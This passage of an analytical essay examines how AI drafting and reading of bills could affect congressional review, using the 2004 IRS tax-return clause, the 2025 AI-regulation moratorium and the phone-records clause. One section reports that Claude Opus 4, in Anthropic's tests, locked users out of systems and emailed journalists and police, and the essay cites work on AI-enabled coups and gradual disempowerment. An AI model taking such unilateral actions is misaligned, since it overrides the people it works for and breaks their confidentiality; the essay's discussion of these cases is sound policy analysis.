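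She did not explain how anyone would establish that. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a measure needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. If read narrowly, the amendment would hardly ever apply, because a legislator who votes for a bill written entirely by a chatbot has still made a decision. If it were read broadly, anyone who disliked a law could try to overturn it by looking for chatbot use in its history, and much of the evidence would be in staff members' private accounts.

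The penalty would also fall on the wrong people. If a court struck down a law that paid rural doctors more, the doctors would lose the money, while the legislator who never learned what was in the bill would keep their seat. The threat of having a law struck down might still make legislative leaders more careful, but the easiest precaution would be a signed statement that a human had made the decisions.

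Another option is to require disclosure, which some legislators already volunteer. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona House, has said that he used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and Clyde Vanel, a Democrat in the New York Assembly, disclosed in 2023 that AI had helped research and draft a bill for tenants. Disclosure would be most useful to the legislative counsel, because an attorney who knows that a chatbot wrote the rural doctors' draft can ask the aide which choices were the member's.

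A label would mean less to the public, since it would not distinguish a bill that AI had only spell-checked from one that nobody had read. It may also distract people from asking whether politicians understand their own policies. In October 2026 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions. Voters may well care about that, which gives politicians a reason to be careful about using AI, or at least to keep quiet about it. But quoting or avoiding a chatbot does not show how well a president understands a policy.

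Legislatures could also require a named person to sign for each provision. Lawyers in American federal civil cases have long had to do something similar, since signing a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers have continued to cite invented cases since then, so a signature backed by fines doesn't ensure that the signer has read the document. But courts often find out, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check the citations. A bill's opponents have less incentive to report a drafting error, because it might embarrass the majority more once the bill is law.

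A signature would do more if the signer had to answer questions. Congress already does something close to this with tax bills. When the tax committees mark one up, the chief of staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation typically sits before the members, describes the proposal and answers their questions in public. Someone who doesn't understand a provision can't hide that for long under questioning. Other committees could ask the sponsor or a named aide to do the same for a few provisions. The minority party would choose them on the day, so that nobody could prepare for only the easy ones.

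Congress could not do this for every amendment when it gives each one half a minute. A determined minority would also use the questions to cause delay, so the committee would need a time limit. The answers would have to be spoken, because an aide could get written ones from the chatbot that wrote the bill.

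## Warnings, refusals and leaks from staff

Questioning a sponsor in public helps only if somebody knows which provision to ask about, and that often takes a warning from someone who knows what the provision does. AI drafting could leave fewer people able to give that warning. But the staff who exposed troubling clauses in the past had not always helped to write them. In two well-documented cases, the people who wrote or approved the clause said nothing in public, and aides elsewhere in Congress raised the alarm after reading the finished text.

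### What an alarm needs

A warning works only if someone knows what a provision does, objects to it, and reaches somebody with the power to change the bill while there is still time. Suppose an attorney notices that the rural doctors' bill would accidentally cut some doctors' pay and tells the aide, but the aide forgets to tell the member. The bill then passes with the mistake in it, even though the attorney did everything right.

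*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for Congress to supervise executive agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do to look for problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and acts when they do. The paper argues that members sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and point them to problems that voters care about. A member who votes for an unread bill relies on alarms in much the same way, assuming that somebody would have spoken up if something were badly wrong.

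That assumption is riskier for bills. People whom an agency has treated badly usually know it and have a reason to complain, but a bill that has not passed has not hurt anyone yet. Someone can raise an alarm about its likely harm only after reading the text or hearing from a person who has.

### The tax-return clause of 2004

On Saturday, November 20, 2004, Congress was due to vote on a $388 billion spending bill of more than 3,000 pages. Section 222, a paragraph on page 1,112, let the chairman of either chamber's appropriations committee designate agents and required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to give them access to its facilities "and any tax returns or return information contained therein". The section overrode any other law on disclosing tax returns, including privacy rules, with penalties of up to five years in prison, that Congress had tightened after the Nixon administration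 went through its enemies' returns.

Richard Efford, an aide who had worked for the House Appropriations Committee for 19 years, told The Washington Post that he had put the provision in the bill, according to Accounting Today's *Aide Takes Blame for Appropriations Bills Flap*. Efford oversaw the IRS budget and wanted to visit a centre where the agency processed returns, but the IRS objected that he might see somebody's return on a screen. He then drafted a change to the tax code that would have given appropriations staff the same inspection rights as the staff of the House's tax-writing committee. The draft was abandoned because of worries about a turf fight with that committee's chairman, so Efford asked the IRS to write something instead.

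Everyone involved seems to have thought that somebody else was checking the wording. IRS commissioner Everson (2004) told a senator, in *Everson Explains IRS Role in Drafting Disclosure Provision in Omnibus Bill*, that his staff had written the text in a hurry. They had expected the House's legislative counsel to perfect it, or someone else to vet it properly, and had not noticed that it lacked the usual protections. Efford trusted the text because it came from the IRS, and changed only a word or two.

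Efford told no elected official about the clause until it was too late to change it, but other appropriations aides in both parties knew. One of them, a Democratic Senate aide, warned in an email that on a "naive reading" staffers could look up a brother-in-law's return "for grins", according to the Post's story, which NBC News Clone carries as *Aide takes blame for tax return provision*. The only result was a sentence in the report accompanying the bill, explaining that the clause was meant for overseeing the IRS. By then Efford had worked until 4 a.m. one night and until 6 p.m. the next day.

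The finished bill reached members at 6 a.m. on the Saturday. Senator Kent Conrad, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, had his staff divide it up by expertise, he later said in the Congressional Record (2004). Steve Bailey, a tax counsel with more than 20 years' experience, took the Treasury section and saw at once what the clause would do, and Conrad then told the Senate.

Like Bailey, Republican aides on the Finance Committee, which handles tax law in the Senate, spotted the clause that morning, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Finance Committee Jurisdiction Over Tax Issues* (2004). They and their Democratic colleagues spent the day trying to have it removed. They had expertise, a correct warning and the support of the committee's chairman, but they made no progress until more senators became involved.

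By the time senators debated the clause that night, the House had voted and gone home. Ted Stevens, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he had not known about it and promised never to use it. Conrad replied that both appropriations chairmen were about to be replaced. When Conrad asked to delete the clause, Stevens objected, because some people would lose legal rights if the bill had to wait until December. The Congressional Record (2004) shows that Stevens then had the Senate pass a separate resolution declaring that the clause had no force. Republican leaders held back the spending bill until the House could return on December 6 to deal with the clause.

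Staff both caused this problem and solved it, so the case is not simply an argument for involving more people. Stevens told the Senate that aides from both parties had read the bill together. They all missed the danger, partly because they were exhausted and partly because they knew what the clause was meant to do. David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said he had heard that two aides fainted while reading another part of the bill, after more than two days without sleep (Congressional Record (2004)). Bailey, who had presumably slept, had only the clause's wording to go on.

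An AI tool does not get tired, and a current model asked to look for privacy problems would very probably have flagged a clause that overrode every law protecting tax returns. But the Senate acted on Bailey's reading because Conrad could stand up on the floor, explain the clause and embarrass the people who were about to vote for it.

### A warning that did not reach the voter

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" by 215 votes to 214. Along with tax and spending provisions, the bill contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote in a June 3 post reproduced by the Washington Examiner that she had not known about the ban, which was on pages 278 and 279. She said she would have voted no if she had known. Her no vote would have defeated the bill unless House leaders had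 found another supporter.

A House committee had published this clause about ten days before the vote, and on May 16, 40 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Greene told a hearing that she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk. She also complained that members get the full text of bills very late, but that can't fully explain why she didn't know about a clause that was already public. Either her staff missed it, or they knew about it and left it out of her briefing, perhaps because they did not realise she would care.

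Greene's own account is the only evidence for this, and claiming ignorance is a convenient way to disown an unpopular vote. But the claim was also embarrassing, since Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill, so she may well have been telling the truth.

She objected too late to affect the House vote, but the bill still had to pass the Senate. Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Speaker Mike Johnson defended the ban and suggested it would stay. But several Republican senators also opposed it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to The Markup (2025).

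More drafters with a conscience would have made no difference here. Greene needed someone to connect a clause that many people were already complaining about with her own beliefs. An aide who knows a member well can do that, and in principle so could a program that compares each new bill with the member's past statements.

### A warning that members heard and could not use

In November 2025 the Senate was about to end the longest government shutdown in American history. In the final hours, Majority Leader John Thune added a clause to the funding bill that let senators sue the government if investigators obtained their phone records without telling them. They could claim $500,000 for each violation as far back as 2022. Eight Republican senators stood to benefit, because the FBI had obtained their call logs while investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 election.

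Several powerful people knew about the clause. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said he had agreed to the language, and a White House official said senators had kept the White House fully informed, according to Freking and Jalonick (2025), in *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government*. Thune told the Senate that the relevant committees had also known. But Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee whose part of the bill contained the clause, said nobody had negotiated it with the subcommittee (Congressional Record (2025)). In the House, nobody had told Speaker Johnson or the chairman of the Appropriations Committee. Even Rick Scott, a Republican senator whom investigators had targeted, said he had "no idea how it got in".

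None of the people who already knew about the clause seems to have warned the public. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said his staff found it soon after the bill came out and he then alerted the press. A reporter posted about it at 2:20 p.m. on November 10, and the Senate passed the bill at 8:58 that evening, according to Show Me Progress (2025), a political blog that reproduced the post and the record of the vote.

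House members had two more days, and many were furious. Democrats proposed an amendment to remove the clause. Deseret News (2025) reported that Republicans were reluctant to support it because a changed bill would have had to go back to the Senate, prolonging the shutdown. Most Republicans voted for the bill. Greg Steube of Florida, one of two Republicans who voted against it, gave the clause as his reason, according to The Week's *GOP retreats from shutdown deal payout provision*.

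A week later the House voted unanimously to repeal the clause, but Thune did not bring the repeal to a vote in the Senate. In January 2026 the House attached the repeal to spending bills that the Senate had to pass within days to avoid another partial shutdown, as Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026) reported. The repeal became law on February 3, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office's *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law* (2026), about twelve weeks after the clause had.

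The House members knew before they voted what the clause did, objected to it and had the votes to remove it. They still let it through because they were unwilling to delay the bill. A leader can therefore protect a clause by putting it in a bill that nobody dares to delay, and extra readers, human or AI, will do little to prevent that. The alarm did lead to the clause's repeal, though, and without the alarm it might still be law.

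### Fewer people who could object

Nobody has reported that AI wrote either of the 2025 clauses. The worry is that AI could make clauses like these easier to write in secret. Everyone who helps with a draft can refuse to continue, argue against it or tell somebody. If 20 people know about a clause and each has an independent 5 percent chance of warning an outsider, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. With three people, it is 14 percent.

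Efford's story shows that when an aide needs help writing a clause, other people learn about it. The IRS refused to let him visit, so he needed a change in the law. He discussed the problem with other aides and then had to tell the IRS what he wanted so that it could write the clause. With a chatbot, he could have had the text within a minute, and nobody at the agency would have known.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a far more dramatic version of this argument. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove that obstacle, particularly if the systems were loyal to one leader.

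The argument about armies applies only partly to legislation. A party leader who drafts a bill with AI still needs a majority of members in both chambers to vote for it. But the leader can keep a clause secret from everyone until the bill comes out. That secrecy may be enough to get the clause passed if members have only a few hours to read the bill, as in 2004, but it helps little if they have a week.

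There are also good reasons to doubt that drafters were ever much of a safeguard. In 2004 aides in both parties knew about the tax-return clause, and the one who worried about it emailed a colleague. In 2025 both parties' Senate leaders knew about the phone-records clause. The 5 percent in the calculation is invented, and the people in a small drafting group are not independent, since they may all want the clause or all believe the same harmless explanation of it.

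But these cases may understate how often insiders speak up. If an aide talks a chairman out of a bad clause, or leaks it early enough to kill it, the clause never appears in a bill and leaves little trace. The committees that hold back text to prevent leaks have presumably seen enough of them to worry.

Leaks are selective, too. Aides are more likely to leak a clause that pays senators, because it makes a good story for a reporter and is useful to the other party. Few would risk their jobs over an accidental cut to rural doctors' pay, which is neither newsworthy nor politically useful, at least until the doctors notice it.

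The legislative counsel are even less likely to leak, because their duty of confidentiality lets them warn only the member who asked for the text. When a chatbot replaces an attorney, Congress loses that private warning, which still matters when the sponsor has made an honest mistake. Efford said he was "dumbfounded" by the uproar, and he would probably have changed the clause if an attorney had told him what it did.

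Party leaders need AI least because they already have loyal aides and, as the political scientist James Curry has documented, keep information to a small circle. Thune surprised the Speaker of the House without AI. It makes more difference to junior aides and ordinary members, who would otherwise have to ask an expert to write the text. They rarely control what goes into a must-pass bill, but Efford was a mid-level aide and his clause got into one.

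If AI reduces only the number of drafters, it probably weakens staff warnings somewhat. It would do more harm if Congress also lost people like Bailey, who immediately understood one paragraph of a huge bill because he had spent two decades working on tax. An office might cut such a post because software can summarise the bill, or keep it and hire someone who has never had to learn the subject.

### Chat logs as evidence

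A worried colleague can't take a chatbot aside, but a chatbot may leave a better record than a conversation in a corridor. After the 2004 clause came to light, it took almost two weeks to establish who had written it. Representative Ernest Istook, who chaired the subcommittee that employed Efford, said the IRS had written it at the request of committee staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Honest Mistakes' or 'Beyond the Pale'?*. A Democratic member told the House that he did not believe any IRS employee could have written something so broad. The answer came from Efford's interview and Everson's letter. If Efford had used a chatbot, the log would have shown what he asked for, including any request for access to individual returns.

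Reporters have already obtained such logs from other governments. In March 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Later that year, reporters in Washington State used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT conversations from Everett and Bellingham.

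The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so nobody could use it to get an aide's logs from a House office. Staff can also delete conversations or use personal accounts, and would have more reason to do so if others could demand the records. Where a records law gives access, a request usually takes weeks or months. Logs can therefore help explain a clause after it has passed, and the prospect of disclosure might deter some people from writing it. Logs would rarely lead to a warning before a vote unless somebody inside the office was reading them.

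### Whether AI could raise the alarm

AI models can refuse a request, and in tests some have also acted against their users. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when Claude Opus 4 had the necessary tools, instructions to show initiative and evidence that its users were doing something seriously wrong, it sometimes locked them out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to rule out reporting people without authorisation, at least for now, because Claude's judgement is not good enough and a mistake could do great harm. Claude may still object or decline to help. Anthropic also worries that AI will replace people who might have refused to help someone seize power illegitimately, so it asks Claude to refuse as well, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have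 always needed.

It would probably not have stopped any of the three clauses. Efford wanted to inspect an agency whose budget he oversaw, the ban on state AI laws was an ordinary if contentious policy, and leaders of both parties had agreed to the phone-records clause. A model that refused requests like these would interfere with elected legislators, who are entitled to propose bad laws. An aide could also try another company's chatbot.

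Members need to explore ideas in confidence, including ideas they later drop, so offices would stop using a model that might send their drafts to outsiders such as reporters. The model would also have little information to judge by, since a single request for text seldom shows who else has agreed to a clause or why.

It would be more useful for the model to warn the person asking. If Efford had given a chatbot the IRS's text, it could have warned him that the clause removed the penalties for disclosing tax returns, and suggested wording that kept them. The IRS staff expected the legislative counsel to give this warning privately, and an AI tool could give it at 4 a.m. to an aide who has no time to call an attorney.

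A warning about what a clause does works only on people who don't want that result. Thune knew what the phone-records clause did and defended it afterwards, so a chatbot's explanation would not have changed anything. Stopping a clause like that takes an opponent who sees the text before the vote and colleagues willing to hold up the bill.

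## Whether AI can do the reading instead

AI could create many more opponents of that kind. A tool that reads every page of a bill as soon as leaders release it could give an ordinary member, a local reporter or a rural doctor answers that only a few insiders used to have. This is the best argument against worrying about AI drafting, because even if fewer staff understand a bill, it might still have more readers than bills do now. But AI reading can replace a knowledgeable intermediary only under certain conditions. The system that comes closest to meeting them does so because knowledgeable people still use it.

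### How leaders gain from unread bills

When most members can't read a bill, whoever controls the text and its timing gains power over them. In *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), the political scientist James Curry describes how House leaders hold back a bill, bring it to a vote quickly, and supply summaries that stress the parts members will like.

An earlier version of the argument, Curry's dissertation *Information Control* (2011), opens with the economic stimulus of 2009. The final text ran to 1,100 pages and 175,000 words. Negotiators filed it at about 10:30 one evening, and the House began debating it 13 hours later. Reading it without a break at 200 words a minute would have taken about 14 and a half hours. The House passed it by 3 p.m. that day, with only seven Democrats voting against it.

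To find out whether leaders did this routinely, Curry interviewed 30 members and aides and collected data on important House bills from 2001 to 2008. One measure was layover, the time between a committee's last action on a bill and the start of floor debate. House rules set a minimum of three legislative days, but the House often waives it. In one test, Curry counted a bill as a priority if it shared a subject with one of the low-numbered bills that the House reserves for the Speaker. In a separate test, a bill counted as a priority if the president had mentioned its subject in that year's State of the Union address.

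| Test of priority | Average layover of priority bills | Average layover of other important bills |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's bills, 2001–08 | 127 hours | 228 hours |
| President's address, 2001–06 | 39 hours | 260 hours |
| President's address, 2007–08 | 40 hours | 191 hours |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't prove that leaders were hiding anything. Leaders also hurry urgent bills, and a short layover does little harm if members have seen drafts for weeks. But some cases are hard to excuse, such as the two-minute layover for a dense 100-page energy tax bill in 2008.

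Leaders were also at least 65 percent more likely to use a "self-executing" rule on priority bills. When the House adopts such a rule to begin a debate, the bill's text changes automatically, so members may have studied an outdated version.

Some members told Curry that the material leaders sent them was one-sided or even misleading. It was especially unhelpful to members from swing districts, who most needed to know which provisions might embarrass them.

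Lee Drutman, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, thought Curry had largely ignored the lobbyists who fill this gap. Drutman was a Senate aide when the draft of the Dodd-Frank banking law came out. He relied on a detailed summary by Davis Polk, a law firm that represented the banks, because the committee's own summary was much thinner.

### Questioning a bill on the night it appears

A current AI model could go through the stimulus bill in minutes. Suppose House leaders release an equally long package the evening before a vote, and it includes the rural doctors' bill. A member who isn't on a health committee could ask the model that night how the package would change doctors' pay in their district, how it differs from the committee's version, and which clauses override existing law. Drutman could have asked similar questions about Dodd-Frank without depending on the banks' lawyers.

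Congress's own experts can't easily do this. In *Are Members of the House of Representatives Legislating in the Dark?* (2022), an episode of the podcast Understanding Congress, Curry said that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) often can't finish studying a proposal before it passes, and that neither CRS nor the Congressional Budget Office can give each member quick answers about a bill already on the floor. In *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026), the American Governance Institute asked a House committee to press CRS for more timely analysis, but even a faster service would struggle to answer 435 members in one evening.

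People outside Congress can question the same text, and there are far more of them. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of asking the question that would reveal a bad clause, the chance that at least one would ask it would be more than 99 percent. These figures are invented, and the chances would not be independent if everyone used similar chatbots, which would miss the same problems however many people asked.

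AI tools also can't find much of what leaders know by reading a bill, because the text leaves it out. Curry points out that leaders are often the only people who attended the negotiations, so only they can credibly say whether members could have got a better deal.

### What existing systems do

The French government uses the best-documented system. Officials at the tax administration, DGFiP, handle thousands of amendments to each budget bill. According to DGFiP's *Peut-on compter sur l’intelligence artificielle ?*, they had 24 to 48 hours to send out a table giving a position on every one.

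*LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier et al., 2024) describes how the government adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, to help summarize amendments. The training data came from 15,397 amendments and the summaries officials had written of them. The model condenses an amendment of about two pages into one neutral sentence, which officials check and use in the file that a minister takes into the chamber.

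Simpler software finds similar amendments from earlier years and sends each new one to the right office. DGFiP says it assigned 90 to 95 percent of about 5,400 amendments to the 2024 budget automatically, with errors in 5 to 10 percent.

Ten experienced tax drafters rated summaries of 30 amendments without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. LLaMandement's summaries averaged 15.1 out of 20, and the drafters' own averaged 16.5. Some drafters may have recognised their own work, and the ratings measured general quality rather than counting errors.

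Some of the model's summaries also failed, despite its good average. Its ratings averaged 15.1 on a scale that stops at 20, with a standard deviation of 6.8. That much spread is possible only if some ratings were below 6, and a minister who relied on one of those summaries would have been poorly served.

These results are old. In the same test, a larger Llama model with no special training scored 15.5 after seeing a few sample summaries, so a current general model would probably beat LLaMandement. It is unclear how much French ministries use the system today.

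French legislators have had less help. Bourgoin-Verdier, Bouligny and colleagues (2026), in *Une feuille de route pour intégrer l’IA au travail parlementaire*, found that neither chamber offered members or their aides an official AI tool as of April 2026. Yet half of the 518 aides in an internal National Assembly survey said they used AI at work every day. Members' aides chose their own chatbots, while the government, which already had the experts, got a purpose-built tool that its officials check.

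Brazil's legislature has its own system, Ulysses. It takes in bills and amendments, flags conflicting amendments, and writes briefings for staff, according to Noveck in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. Staff can check a briefing with subject experts that Ulysses suggests, but it is unclear how accurate the briefings are.

Digital Democracy, a public website run by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, combines transcripts of California's legislative hearings with legislators' votes and campaign donations. AI helps produce the transcripts and suggests leads, which reporters follow up. The site is better at showing how legislators behave than at explaining what a clause does.

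Italy's Legis AI Platform, described in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs to Support and Monitor Legislative Systems* (Colombo, 2024), deals more directly with the text. It takes a draft law from the parliament's public data and finds existing laws on the same topic. Other software then measures features such as sentence length, and a language model writes up the comparison. The model has little opportunity to invent anything because it only reports the figures it is given. In 2024, tests with legal experts were still being planned.

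A clause can be easy to read and still be harmful. The 2004 clause that opened tax returns to congressional staff was a single paragraph. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* uses AI to audit Greek laws, but its complexity score doesn't measure harm either. The score starts at 3.0, adds 0.6 for each hedging phrase and 0.04 for each reference to another law, and is capped at 10. The tax-return clause overrode other laws without naming them, so by itself it would score about 3. A long bill with 175 references would score 10 with or without such a clause.

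### More detailed laws

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to help legislators read laws and write more detailed ones. They think demand for detailed laws is growing. One study they cite found that major laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex than similar ones passed when one party controlled both branches. A Congress that distrusts the president has good reason to leave agencies less discretion. The Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws in 2024, when it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

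Legislators need help to write so much detail, and lobbyists offer it for free. Sanders and Schneier cite another study that found that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Their argument suggests that AI will make legislators less dependent on lobbyists, though they don't quite predict this. A part-time legislator who can get a competent draft from a chatbot has less need for one from a trade association.

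That would help, though probably only partly, because lobbyists know their industries and can use AI too. Sanders and Schneier warn that tools able to find loopholes could also create them for private interests.

There is also the objection that longer laws need more reading. AI can read 3,000 pages almost as easily as 1,000, but the people who have to judge its answers don't have three times as many hours. AI also lets leaders who want to bury a clause produce more text to bury it in. Of the tactics Curry studied, bill complexity had the most consistent link with party-line voting, according to Drutman's review.

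France shows how the volume could grow. Senators there proposed an average of about 4,900 amendments a year in the 1990s and about 11,200 in recent years. Chatbots can't explain most of that increase, but they make further growth easier. A former aide told Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues that some members closely follow rankings of how many amendments each one produces.

AI is very good at comparing every use of a phrase across a huge bill, which people do badly. Sanders and Schneier give the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Four badly chosen words nearly brought it down in the Supreme Court in 2015, putting the health care of more than 7 million people at risk.

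### What it takes to replace a person

AI can do the work of an aide or attorney who has read the bill only if someone who knows what to ask uses it early enough before the vote, and the answer reaches somebody who can act on it. The tool must also not share the drafting tool's mistakes.

AI helps most with the shortage of time. Curry's average layover of 39 hours is very short for a person with 1,000 pages to read but ample for a model. But nobody can use an answer about a bill with a two-minute layover, and a self-executing rule can make an answer out of date. Members also need time to check the tool's answers and persuade colleagues. A reporter publicised the 2025 phone-records clause more than six hours before the Senate voted, and the Senate still passed it.

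As AI drafting spreads, it gets harder to ensure that the AI checking a bill is independent of the one that drafted it, because readers often can't tell which tool wrote a text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a significant and fast-growing share of AI-written text in parliamentary motions in English and Swedish, and none of the motions disclosed it. A member who wanted to check a bill with a different model would have to guess which one had drafted it.

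Choosing a different model may not help, since models share blind spots. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether people and models could infer a contract's missing terms from the rest of the contract. In 84 runs, models correctly answered the main question about a contract for bottles. All 84 then got the follow-up question wrong, and 81 gave the same wrong answer. People did far better on that question, although the models did well on some of the others.

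A member could also make the tool less reliable by giving it the leaders' explanation along with the bill. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether seven models noticed that a newer clause had replaced an older one. Given both versions, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a problem in all 42 cases, while the weakest model did so in 14. The researchers then added a record of which clauses were still in force, from which they had deleted some of the links that showed replacements. On the clauses with missing links, Claude's detection rate fell from 92 to 67 percent, and a smaller model's fell from 41 to 7 percent.

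Those last results cover only six clauses for Claude and nine for the smaller model, and models newer than Claude Opus 4.5 may be harder to mislead. But a leadership summary that omits a clause could have the same effect as the damaged record. It would be safer to ask a model about the bill alone first, then compare its answer with the summary.

Knowing what to ask is the condition ordinary users are least likely to meet. In *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources of Their Own*, Curry calls reading a bill "far from enough" without technical knowledge. A chatbot supplies some of that knowledge, but the user still has to ask the right questions. An aide who asks whether the rural doctors' bill raises the payment rate will be told, correctly, that it does. Someone who knows Medicare would ask what doctors will receive after every later adjustment, and might then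 learn about the distant multiplier.

The user also has to recognise a bad answer. Fabien Brunet, who represents a group of French parliamentary aides, told Bourgoin-Verdier and colleagues that AI will take a news article about a radical amendment and present the amendment as enacted law. An experienced aide would find that suspicious, but a newcomer might put it in a memo.

Asking a model to list everything suspicious would avoid the need for good questions, but may produce too many warnings. Nobody seems to have tested 2026 models on bills with harmful clauses planted in them. The closest evidence comes from *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), which looked for contradictions in ten companies' privacy policies. Language models found real contradictions that specialised software missed, but even in the best set-up, only 26.3 percent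 of the contradictions they reported were real.

At that rate, 100 warnings about a bill would include about 74 false alarms. An aide who spent five minutes on each warning would need more than eight hours. A tax counsel with 20 years' experience could dismiss many at a glance, so the tool helps most where Congress has kept its experts. Better models should raise fewer false alarms. Experts could also write good questions once for everybody to use, although no standard list would cover the Medicare multiplier.

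LLaMandement comes closest to meeting all these conditions. It works within the officials' deadline, the officials who check its summaries know tax law, and the minister they brief can oppose an amendment in the chamber. Members, rather than the model, wrote the amendments, although some of their aides now use chatbots to help. But most of this depends on the officials. The system saves them time, and without them the minister would have an unchecked summary that might be a bad one.

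Public tools can reach people who know exactly what to ask, such as a doctor who has billed Medicare for decades, but those people usually can't change the bill. Brazil's Senate addresses this by letting citizens submit questions for committee hearings. AI groups similar questions, and staff pass the most relevant to the chair, who decides which to use. Noveck reports that people sent in 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024 and that senators responded to about 90 percent. An American doctor who found the multiplier the night before a vote would have to phone the member's office and hope that whoever answered understood the problem.

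## Whether the legislator's vote becomes a formality

If nobody in the office understands the bill, the doctor's call changes nothing and the member votes as planned. Some votes were formalities long before AI, but AI makes them more likely when it replaces the last person who understood the text and could have objected. It does much less harm where experts still check the draft.

### Two arguments about the same vote

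The argument that AI only continues an old practice goes like this:

1. Most members have never read most of the bills they vote on.
2. They review a bill through memos, briefings and the advice of people they trust.
3. AI changes who drafts the text but leaves those advisers in place.
4. So AI leaves legislative review about as good or as bad as it was.

The argument that AI changes the nature of the vote starts from the same habit:

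1. Voting on an unread bill was acceptable because somebody involved in preparing it understood the text and could explain it, correct it or object to it.
2. AI can write both the text and the summary that members rely on, without any person understanding either.
3. A member who trusts such a summary is not relying on anyone's judgement of the text.
4. That member approves the bill in name only.

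Both sides accept that members don't read bills, but they disagree about whether the advisers stay in place once AI does the drafting. In Congress, the same few people have largely done both the drafting and the reviewing, though the continuity argument treats these as separate jobs. The attorney who writes the rural rate is the one who would notice that it conflicts with the distant multiplier. If a chatbot writes the rate, that check disappears unless someone deliberately does it as a separate step.

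So the answer can differ between legislatures, and even between bills within the same legislature. The continuity argument applies fairly well to a House bill that an attorney rewrites, but it may not apply to one that the counsel's office only formats.

Even before AI drafting, legislatures sometimes passed text that nobody had understood. When Congress passed the tax-return clause in 2004, the people who had handled it each thought somebody else was checking the wording. Anyone who objects to AI drafting because a knowledgeable person must vouch for a bill also has to object to some bills written entirely by people.

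### Whether governments need people to run them

A broader theory suggests that losing these people could matter even if the laws stayed well drafted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people both because people control them openly, for example by voting, and because governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and so can't ignore them entirely. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

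Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to fade if AI does most of this work. Elections would continue but might matter less. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is".

A party leader who wants a bill needs somebody to write it, and that person can ask what the bill is for or point out that it won't work. The leader has to listen, at least a little, because without the drafter there is no text. A leader who can get the text from a chatbot has less reason to listen.

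The theory fits drafting less well than it fits taxes or armies, though. A few thousand congressional staff are a poor stand-in for the public, and senior aides have often misjudged what their constituents want. Members would still need voters' support even if Congress stopped needing its drafters. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could make law so complex that people can't deal with it unaided, which would make voting and protest less effective. That fear is reasonable, but human experts can produce such law without AI, as they did with the Medicare payment formula.

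The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the whole theory in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" His question applies the continuity argument to all of society, and it is fair to ask about Congress. Cowen also doubts that AI systems would collude against people, and expects checks and balances to last. But the theory doesn't require collusion. Hundreds of offices could each give up some expertise to save time, and Congress would end up knowing much less without anyone planning it.

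*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum for AI safety researchers, responds directly to the passage about AI-written legislation. It argues that there is little wrong with the arrangement if the AI is well aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people really want. Refusing to hand over the work could be the bigger mistake, it argues, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. It also argues that people with formal power would probably keep it, so the more likely danger is that a few people gain power at everyone else's expense.

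That last point fits Congress well, because party leaders already gain from bills that members can't read. Ordinary members, but not leaders, would lose influence.

The point about alignment is harder to apply, because even a model that does exactly what its user wants may be serving a party leader rather than the member who votes. People also disagree about how much a rural doctor should earn, so the model has no single wish to carry out. The notes' expectation that society will deal with gradual problems as they appear depends on somebody noticing them.

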